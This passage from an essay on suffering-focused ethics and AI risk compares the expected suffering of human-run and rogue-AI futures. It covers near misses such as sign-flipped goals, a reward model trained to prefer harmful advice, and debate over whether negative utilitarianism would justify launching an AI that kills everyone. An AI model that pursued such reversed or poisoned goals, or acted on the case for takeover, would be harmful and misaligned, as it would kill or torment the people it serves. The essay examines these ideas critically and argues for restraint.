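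| Leave out new physics and new ways to reduce suffering | −110 | −208.2 | Rogue AI |

Cutting the entry for valued simulations by a fifth would be enough to make the human-run future come out better. The third row covers an AI whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer, and is easier to achieve in a smaller universe. Tomasik supposes that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it, so the entry changes from −100 to +50. He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers but doesn't know by how much. If we halve the entry for valued simulations, the human-run future still comes out better as long as the chance of a minimizer is below about 21 percent.

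Without the most speculative entries, the human-inspired AI causes nearly twice as much suffering as the rogue one. But almost half of its remaining total comes from a single guess about valued simulations. Tomasik writes that his analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might dominate everything else, so the list is more useful for identifying important questions than for answering them.

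The totals also leave out happiness. If happiness and suffering can be measured in the same units, someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would accept the extra 18.2 units of suffering in return for more than 182 extra units of happiness. Only someone who gives happiness little or no weight would prefer the rogue AI because of a difference this small.

### Empathy and the demand for minds

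Empathy can prevent a lot of suffering when doing so takes few extra resources. Lukas Gloor expects a superintelligence with compassionate goals to run fewer or less detailed simulations, and to accept slightly less efficient robots that are happy most of the time. If workers that don't suffer required 1 percent more resources than workers that do, a civilization would have to care about suffering only a little to choose them, but it would have to care a great deal if they required twice as much. An AI with no concern for suffering would not accept even the 1 percent increase.

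But people may also want many more minds to exist. Yudkowsky has written about "Fun Theory", which is partly about how the future could avoid being boring and repetitive. Tomasik thinks a future with so much novelty might contain vastly more sentience than one full of paperclips. If people created a hundred times as many feeling minds as a rogue AI, total suffering would be lower only if each mind suffered, on average, less than 1 percent as much as the AI's.

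People's treatment of farmed animals is some of the best evidence of how much they will give up to spare minds unlike their own from suffering. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret uses this evidence to argue that an AI could cause astronomical suffering even while faithfully doing what people want. Moret is criticizing "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. The standard version counts only the wishes of humans alive today, so animals and digital minds matter only as far as those humans would care about them.

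Moret compares this with an AI that follows only the idealized wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection, the executive might care about everyone equally, but few of us would want to depend on that. We would trust him even less if he had already kept everyone else in conditions like those of factory farms for a benefit as small as the taste of meat. Moret thinks humanity's record with animals should lower our trust in humanity in the same way.

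According to Moret, Yudkowsky and others reply that if people ought to care about animals, their idealized wishes will include that concern. This may be true, and what people buy in supermarkets is only weak evidence of what they would want after long reflection. But the reply helps only if the AI follows those idealized wishes. An AI that served people's present preferences could expand today's treatment of animals long before anyone reconsidered it.

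Moret also gives three practical reasons why digital minds and animals would be easier victims than humans:

- **Copying:** it probably takes fewer resources to copy a suffering digital mind than to raise another suffering human.
- **Persistence:** a population of suffering animals or digital minds can continue without anyone maintaining it, whereas humans would try to take control, improve their lives or stop having children.
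- **Doubt:** it is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering, so someone who would never knowingly cause agony might take the risk.

Moret proposes that the AI be guided by the idealized wishes of all sentient beings, not only humans, and that each new being be included as soon as it exists. Moret thinks this would make astronomical suffering from the AI's own actions almost impossible, because the potential victims would strongly oppose it. The proposal depends on the AI recognizing which systems can feel, and nobody has a reliable test for that. It would also require humans to share control with an enormous number of other minds.

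Current policy gives little sign of such generosity toward animals. Stewart and Ronen Bar analyzed intergovernmental frameworks for governing AI and found that these systematically leave out animals' interests, as Stewart reports in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*. The few that mention animals usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem.

A civilization that cared nothing for its digital workers would treat them as an indifferent AI would, and even slight concern would make their treatment slightly better. A human-run future would therefore contain more suffering than one run by an indifferent AI only if people created more minds or wanted some of them to suffer.

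### Cruelty and flawed values

Some people want others to suffer. Gloor worries about a future that gives every person, including a few sadists, an astronomical amount of resources to use as they please. If eight billion people divided 10^22 stars equally, each would receive more than a trillion. A single sadist whom nobody had the right to stop could cause far more suffering than Earth has ever contained.

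Revenge is a more common motive than sadism. In his essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have long regarded eternal torture as just punishment for unbelief. He imagines such values spreading among the world's elites. He also saw many progressives take pleasure in the personal misfortunes of members of the Trump administration in 2017 and 2018. He considers such feelings usually harmless and admits to occasionally having them, but takes them as a sign of how many vicious impulses people have.

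Tomasik thinks shared human instincts make the worst changes in values unlikely, because it is hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as possible. He also finds it plausible that people's values will improve over at least the next few decades. A society that opposed torture could outlaw it with little sacrifice by everyone else, however rich its sadists were. Cruelty would therefore be most dangerous if nobody could enforce common rules, or if a cruel person or movement controlled the AI.

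Values can also cause suffering without any cruelty. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, cites the denial of morphine to dying patients as an example. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, extend the concern to advanced AI. They divide the risks into three categories: people misusing AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values.

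Leighton and Veldran consider the third category the most overlooked. An AI could understand present-day society perfectly and carry out its values exactly, yet still produce a terrible result. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to other planets, make many copies of lives that contain severe and chronic suffering, or pursue some measure of success that ignores suffering. They fear that alignment with current values would preserve our moral blind spots, perhaps "locking them in as durable features of the future".

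Their paper recommends that developers assess how AI systems affect suffering, and that people keep responsible control over those systems. It describes ways aligned AI could go wrong but doesn't show that these are more likely or worse than the dangers of misaligned AI. It also counts a "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life among those dangers, though an absolute negative utilitarian might welcome it. So even people who put suffering first can disagree about which outcomes to call risks.

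### Near misses

An attempt to give an AI human values might also nearly succeed. In Tomasik's simplest example of a near miss, which he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect mathematical description *V* of what humanity values. It is supposed to maximize *V*, but an error adds a minus sign, so it maximizes −*V* and makes *V* as low as possible. Because *V* describes what people care about in full detail, minimizing it produces exactly what they would hate most, and the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

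Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, but small reversals do happen. In 2016 a colleague asked Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, about an email warning of an attack on the campaign chairman's account. Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", though he later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The warning was itself the attack, and the hackers got in, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

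A similar accident happened during the training of a language model at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward the model was learning to maximize, resulting in "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text close to natural language. As a result, the model still wrote naturally but was trained to produce the most negative content.

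*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows that an AI's preferences can turn harmful without much loss of ability. Puri and Prakash trained two reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems during training, on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. One model had never preferred the harmful answer in their tests on practical advice. After training, it preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from other fields, yet it lost only about 5 points on a standard benchmark. But on broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it chose the harmful answer only 17 percent of the time after the medical training and 37 percent after the financial training.

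Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI gets the design of a happy mind slightly wrong, perhaps by leaving out some detail of the human brain to save computing power. The resulting minds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia, or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. Their suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI would not be trying to cause it, but there could be an astronomical number of these minds.

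Near misses are especially dangerous when an AI is meant to minimize something that is already rare. Suppose the default future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas a SignFlip would produce the full amount. On this simple calculation, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a SignFlip exceeds one in a million. The human-run future has 10 units of suffering, so at the same ratio a SignFlip would produce 10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of that would double the expected total.

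If an AI's goal were reversed, someone who wanted to maximize paperclips would lose little, because almost every future contains few paperclips compared with how many are possible. Someone who wants to maximize happiness also loses little if the AI only minimizes happiness. But classical utilitarianism counts suffering too, and its worst outcome is the same as that of negative utilitarianism. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for "positive utilitarianism", which counts happiness but not suffering, since reversing that goal would not direct an AI to create suffering.

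The advice is different for MisconfiguredMinds, a near miss in which an AI asked to create happy minds creates miserable ones. A negative utilitarian would be the safest person to choose the AI's goal, because they wouldn't ask for a universe full of happy minds. Persuading others to care about more kinds of minds could make this type of near miss worse. Tomasik estimates from neuron counts that about 28 cow brains could run on the computing power one human brain needs. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than one twenty-eighth as much as a human would therefore count more suffering if the error produced miserable cows than if it produced miserable humans.

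### Whether partial success is worse than failure

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0 and 100 percent and peaks somewhere in between. If nobody worked on alignment and the result was a paperclip maximizer, the risk of a near miss would be practically zero. Perfect alignment would also leave no risk. The risk peaks in between, when researchers can give an AI goals close to human values but cannot ensure that people will notice and correct mistakes. More alignment work raises the risk before this peak and lowers it afterwards.

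In 2021 Michael St. Jules asked on a forum whether work on AI safety prevents more s-risks than it causes. Part of the debate was about whether better alignment would now raise or lower the risk. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and noted his conflict of interest, compared alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is an excellent future, and some other parts of the board are terrible ones. Missing the board scores zero, because an AI with a random goal would probably have no use for conscious minds. Byrnes expects us to hit the board anyway, since everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they intend, so better aim should move us closer to the bullseye.

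St. Jules was not convinced, because he thought that moving an AI's goals from random toward human could increase its interest in sentience at any point along that continuum. The AI might then create more minds, or get into conflicts with others that do not share its values. Byrnes replied that safety research includes deciding whether to try to give AIs human values at all, and that researchers can recommend against trying if it proves too likely to backfire.

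The behavior of AI systems has since given some support to Byrnes's claim that we are likely to hit the board. Language models learn from human writing, and when their training goes wrong they can behave like human villains instead of pursuing goals unrelated to people. But an AI that hits the board may still be on the rising side of the curve. In its annual review for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls malicious AI personas a failure of alignment that is "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective". Its researchers have also studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful.

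Total suffering need not peak where near-miss risk does. Tomasik gives two reasons for doubting that near misses are worse overall. First, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid causing the worst agony, such as physical torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximizer would run painful simulations if it found them useful. Second, many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what sentience is and so create far fewer feeling minds than an aligned AI would. SignFlip and more realistic errors like it could still outweigh both points even if they are very unlikely, and Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall.

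Gloor is more favorable to alignment, which he thinks is probably good even on downside-focused views, though with high variance. An aligned AI could prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause as a by-product. He expects the great majority of flawed attempts at alignment to turn out no worse than ordinary misalignment, but a few to be exceptionally bad. He judges alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to those few outcomes, and strongly positive if they make a serious effort to avoid them.

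Gloor is more guarded in his later essay, *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*. He writes that additional alignment work probably makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely, so its overall effect is hard to determine. AI companies would also keep trying to align their systems if altruistic researchers stopped. He therefore expects measures aimed directly at the worst outcomes to make more difference than alignment work in general. One such measure is preventing AIs from developing malevolent motives, which could help even if alignment otherwise failed.

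When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned probabilities to these outcomes, Gloor answered, "Not in any principled way, no". He guesses that if civilization spreads through space, a future with nearly as much happiness as possible and only a little suffering is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. He also thinks such a future is very unlikely to consist almost entirely of suffering. Most of his probability therefore falls between these extremes.

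Gloor doubts that better estimates would change many people's priorities. Someone strongly focused on suffering would try to prevent the worst outcomes even if they were quite unlikely, while someone who gives happiness equal weight would do so only if they were much more likely. Better estimates could more easily change how people rank the futures. Tomasik's totals for the two AIs differ by less than 10 percent, so a modest correction to one entry could change which AI is preferable to someone who counts only suffering.

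## Whether the ranking would justify letting AI take over

A person who ranks a universe of unfeeling machines above a human future might still refuse to help create that universe. Critics of negative utilitarianism argue that the theory does not permit this refusal, because it judges acts only by the suffering that results.

### The world destruction argument

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that nothing good can make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. The argument, which has five steps, has become the most common one against negative utilitarianism.

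1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to less suffering.
2. Someone might be able to kill all sentient beings painlessly, in a situation where every alternative would lead to more suffering.
3. Killing everyone would then be the only right thing to do.
4. But killing everyone would be wrong.
5. So negative utilitarianism is mistaken.

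Knutsson emphasizes that the argument is about killing. Critics also complain that negative utilitarians care too little about happiness, but that complaint would apply even if humanity peacefully chose to have no more children.

In the AI version, an engineer is certain that the AI she is about to launch will kill everyone painlessly, take over the universe, feel nothing and create nothing that feels. If the alternative is the human-run future, she is choosing between 0 units of suffering and 10, so negative utilitarianism requires her to launch the AI.

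In an online debate, one critic objected less to this conclusion than to how easily the theory leads to it. Someone who merely gives suffering extra weight would have to compare what the launch prevents with what it destroys, and might decide against launching. For an absolute negative utilitarian, good things such as love, friendship and adventure would not be even "a feather on the scale" in favor of letting humanity live, while any suffering would count against it.

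A defender replied that these things do matter, because they help prevent suffering. Friendship helps people cope with stress, for instance, and secret killings out of compassion could cause widespread panic if discovered. The critic then imagined a button that would end all life forever. If nobody presses it, billions of people will live happily for billions of years, and the only suffering will be a barely noticeable itch that the person at the button feels for a second or two. The defender's reasons don't help here, because pressing the button would leave nobody to feel stress or panic. An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian has to press it. Someone with a threshold view doesn't have to, but would if the itch were replaced by torture severe enough to cross the threshold.

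In another online debate, a participant suggested that a superintelligence committed to negative utilitarianism could make everyone permanently blissful instead of killing them. A critic answered that killing people takes less work than keeping them alive, and that even a paperclip maximizer would count as an improvement on the current world. The second claim is true only if the maximizer creates less suffering than people would, but the engineer in the example is certain that it will.

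### Replacing humanity with happier beings

Knutsson argues that the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, because classical utilitarians face an objection at least as persuasive. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place. In one of Knutsson's versions, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering.

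A classical utilitarian scores the content AI cosmos, at three times its original size, 480 units above the human-run future. On this view, an engineer who could launch that AI would have to do so even if it killed everyone, as long as the deaths lowered the total by less than 480 units. A negative utilitarian would have to refuse, because the larger AI cosmos contains more suffering than the human-run future.

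Knutsson finds killing to increase happiness harder to defend than killing to reduce suffering. People generally object least to killing that prevents something worse, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a person who is about to commit murder. But these examples help negative utilitarians less than they seem to, because most of the people a takeover would kill are neither in agony like the animal nor dangerous like the would-be murderer.

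Some classical utilitarians welcome the idea of replacing humans. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot and thinks humans should make way for beings with far better lives. He may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. The commentary in AI Frontiers warns that such ideas influence the AI industry. It cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. But the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the utilitarians it names would endorse extinction.

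Even if Knutsson is right, he has shown only that the two theories are equally vulnerable. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill everyone can reject both. The parallel also fails for the engineer whose AI would feel nothing. Unless classical utilitarians expected the human future to be miserable, they would count her launch as an enormous loss and would favor a takeover only if the machines were happy.

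### Doubts about the ranking

Some replies deny that a takeover would be the better option. One is that things other than suffering, such as premature deaths, frustrated preferences or violated rights, can also make an outcome bad. If so, the unfeeling universe scores below 0 once we include how it came about. But as with the hard form of the asymmetry view, a fixed number of deaths can outweigh only a limited amount of suffering.

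Another reply is that a takeover might increase suffering. Knutsson considers how someone might kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to make, as would self-replicating nanorobots. AI seems more likely to succeed, but it is also more likely to fill space with new sentient beings. For a negative utilitarian who wants a painless end to all life, the most practical method therefore carries the greatest risk of astronomical suffering.

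Human extinction by other means might not reduce suffering either. Wild animals would have more room to multiply and nobody to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again, or aliens might colonize the space humans left empty and cause more suffering than humans would have.

The worse a failure could be, the surer a negative utilitarian would need to be that it won't happen. For the grim AI cosmos, a chance of failure below one in thirty was low enough. If failure meant a million times as much suffering as in the human-run future, the chance would have to be below one in a million. No theory of consciousness has enough support to justify that much confidence that an AI spread across galaxies would contain no suffering.

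But a human-run future could also go terribly wrong, for example through a near miss. By Brian Tomasik's rough totals, a human-run future would contain slightly more suffering than one run by a rogue AI. Uncertainty is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that a takeover would reduce suffering, but it doesn't show that a takeover would increase it. Uncertainty also gives the engineer in the example no reason to hold back, because she is certain by stipulation.

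### Reasons not to act on the ranking

The engineer could accept that the unfeeling universe would be better and still refuse to launch the AI. In its critique of Ord's essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that people can combine an asymmetry between happiness and suffering with values that forbid destroying the world. Clark Wolf, Jamie Mayerfeld and Magnus Vinding have done so. Someone who takes this position rejects the first step of the argument, because they don't think the rightness of an act depends only on the suffering that results. They are therefore not strict negative utilitarians.

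A rule against killing forbids the engineer from launching the AI, but it may not require anyone to stop her. Suppose a colleague discovers that an AI built by someone else will kill everyone, and thinks the resulting universe would be better than a human future. If his only duty is not to kill, he could keep quiet. To condemn his silence, we also need a duty to protect people that holds even when he thinks protecting them will lead to a worse future. Adding this duty is plausible, since most people accept a duty to warn others of mortal danger, at least when doing so is easy.

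Utilitarians often say that people usually achieve the best results by following rules such as "do not kill" instead of calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson doesn't think this rescues either kind of utilitarianism. Killing everyone could still be right by the theory's standard, even if a person with good habits would never do it. And if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should when the stakes are this high.

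The need for cooperation is a further reason for restraint. Most people want humanity to continue, and people who put suffering first need their help to prevent the worst outcomes. Anyone who tried to bring about extinction would lose that help and make others less willing to compromise. Lukas Gloor gives the example of two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. If they cannot agree, the pessimist could try to sabotage the optimist's work, but Gloor thinks no good can come of that. A policy of sabotage would set even people with the same values against one another when they disagreed about facts.

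Knutsson also describes an argument for cooperation that relies on a less common theory of choice, which holds that a choice should take account of what it indicates as well as what it causes. In a very large universe, many agents may reason much as we do but have different values. If a negative utilitarian decides to kill everyone for the sake of her values, she should expect more of these agents to act just as ruthlessly for theirs, even though her decision would not cause them to. Some of them may cause enormous suffering. The argument also requires enough similar agents making choices with high enough stakes.

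The critic who imagined the button asked whether cooperation could be the reason not to press it. Once everyone is dead, nobody can retaliate or withdraw their help, so the tactical reasons no longer apply in the case where they are most needed. Gloor's answer doesn't depend on tactics. He thinks morality consists partly of care for others and partly of respect for their goals, as in a social contract. Someone whose care for others focused entirely on suffering could still regard extinction as unacceptable because people want the future to go on. This explains better than the tactical argument why the engineer would wrong the people she killed, but it means giving up the idea that only suffering matters.

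### What suffering-focused writers recommend

Gloor advises people with downside-focused views not to increase the risk of extinction and to look for more cooperative ways to prevent bad futures. But he doubts that they should put much effort into preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Survival makes it more likely that humans will spread suffering through space, so preventing these catastrophes might even do harm from a purely downside-focused perspective. He thinks the effect is limited because civilization would probably recover from such a catastrophe and colonize space later anyway.

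Misaligned AI is different because it would probably colonize space itself. Preventing misaligned AI could reduce suffering as well as save lives, so people who disagree about the value of happiness can work on it together.

Gloor uses an example to explain why he would rather prevent very bad futures than try to create a utopia. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is today, and a 10 percent chance that space colonization produces vast suffering and hardly any happiness. We could either turn the first future into a paradise or lower the probability of the second by one percentage point. If the second future contains a billion times as much suffering as the first, lowering its probability prevents a hundred million times as much expected suffering as creating the paradise.

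Moral uncertainty also favors restraint, because a takeover would be irreversible and the person who allowed it might be wrong about ethics. Some people argue that humanity should therefore survive first and settle these questions later, since our descendants could still decide not to colonize space. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but is often overrated. If careful and compassionate people control the future, he reasons, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to occur where such people have lost control, and nobody there could act on what they had concluded.

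### Designing AI to fail safely

In his work on suffering-focused AI safety, Gloor argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than achieving an excellent one. For a reliably excellent outcome, the right people would have to build the first superintelligence, know which values to give it, know how to do so, and perhaps solve difficult problems about how it should make decisions. If each of these four conditions independently had a 70 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24 percent. Preventing the worst outcomes may not require all of them. DiGiovanni also thinks preventing them could be easier than fully solving alignment, but says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

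One of Gloor's proposals is to give an AI a simpler fallback goal, which would take over if its main goal failed certain safety tests. Sotala and Gloor suggest that the AI could, for example, buy time for people to solve alignment more carefully. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the AI would have to switch goals at the right time.

A fallback goal of reducing suffering would invite the extortion that Sotala and Gloor warn about. An AI that pursued this goal literally might also reach the conclusion of the world destruction argument and kill everyone.

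For early experiments, Gloor proposes "dummy goals" that are easy to program and interesting enough to let researchers measure an AI's progress. They should also lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. He thinks researchers who don't expect such a leap might still accept this precaution.

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies similar reasoning to an AI's main goal. It defines a hyperexistential risk as any AI that would produce something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. One danger is an error like Tomasik's SignFlip, which reverses the goal of an AI that has a complete description of human values. Even without an error, such an AI would know which outcome people would hate most, and an extortionist could threaten to bring it about.

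A decoy seems like an easy way to prevent this. Designers could make the AI regard one meaningless event as the worst possible outcome, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on paper. If an error reversed its goal, the AI would fill the universe with paper bearing that string, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the string instead of threatening torture.

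Yudkowsky explains why this wouldn't work. The AI would realize that the decoy event was a danger only because its own goal singled it out, so it would leave the decoy out when it designed its successor. It might keep a decoy that would occur anyway at least once in the history of the universe. The designers would then have to give the decoy just enough weight that the AI tried to prevent it without neglecting everything else.

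Yudkowsky prefers that an early AI not have a complete description of human values. Such an AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effects that its operators had not approved. If it learned from human judgments, people could label death and anything worse as equally bad. Reversing its goal would then not direct it toward torture, because it would have no information that torture is worse than death.

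This approach cannot prevent extinction. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small error away from one that destroys it. The worst outcomes are a much narrower target, so designers may be able to stay far away from them. That would be hard with today's language models, though, because they are trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about what people fear most. Developers cannot easily remove that knowledge, so they would have to keep it from shaping the model's goals.

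People can support this kind of design even if they disagree about how bad a universe full of paperclips would be. Yudkowsky regards such a universe as a catastrophe, while an absolute negative utilitarian might prefer it to a human future, but both would consider a universe of torture far worse.

### Suffering-focused AI governance

In 2026 this search for common ground extended to public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research on how laws, institutions and norms for AI could best reduce suffering. Most existing proposals for governing AI respond to concerns such as cyberattacks, bioweapons or economic disruption. Researchers would study whether those proposals also reduce suffering and, if not, how to change them. They would pay particular attention to animals, the long-term future and artificial minds, and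 would choose problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how few people work on them.

Many of the measures would be familiar, such as better monitoring of AI systems, limits on their use and international cooperation. This should make them easier for people with other priorities to accept, but it also makes it harder to tell what a focus on suffering would change. So far, the proposal is more persuasive as a list of neglected questions than as a set of policies.

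Leighton and Veldran are clearer about which outcomes they want to prevent. They center policy on preventing suffering but do not aim for an empty universe, since their list of risks includes AI killing humans and AI eliminating all sentient life. They also call for international cooperation based on compassionate values.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* is cautious about recommending any particular intervention. Alignment research could make AI easier to misuse, or lead to systems that carry out instructions in perverse ways. Regulations could be impossible to enforce or have unintended effects, and slowing AI development also raises difficult questions. The essay therefore favors work that could help in many scenarios, such as building a community around suffering-focused governance and studying artificial suffering, cooperation between AIs,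 and ways to prevent the worst outcomes.
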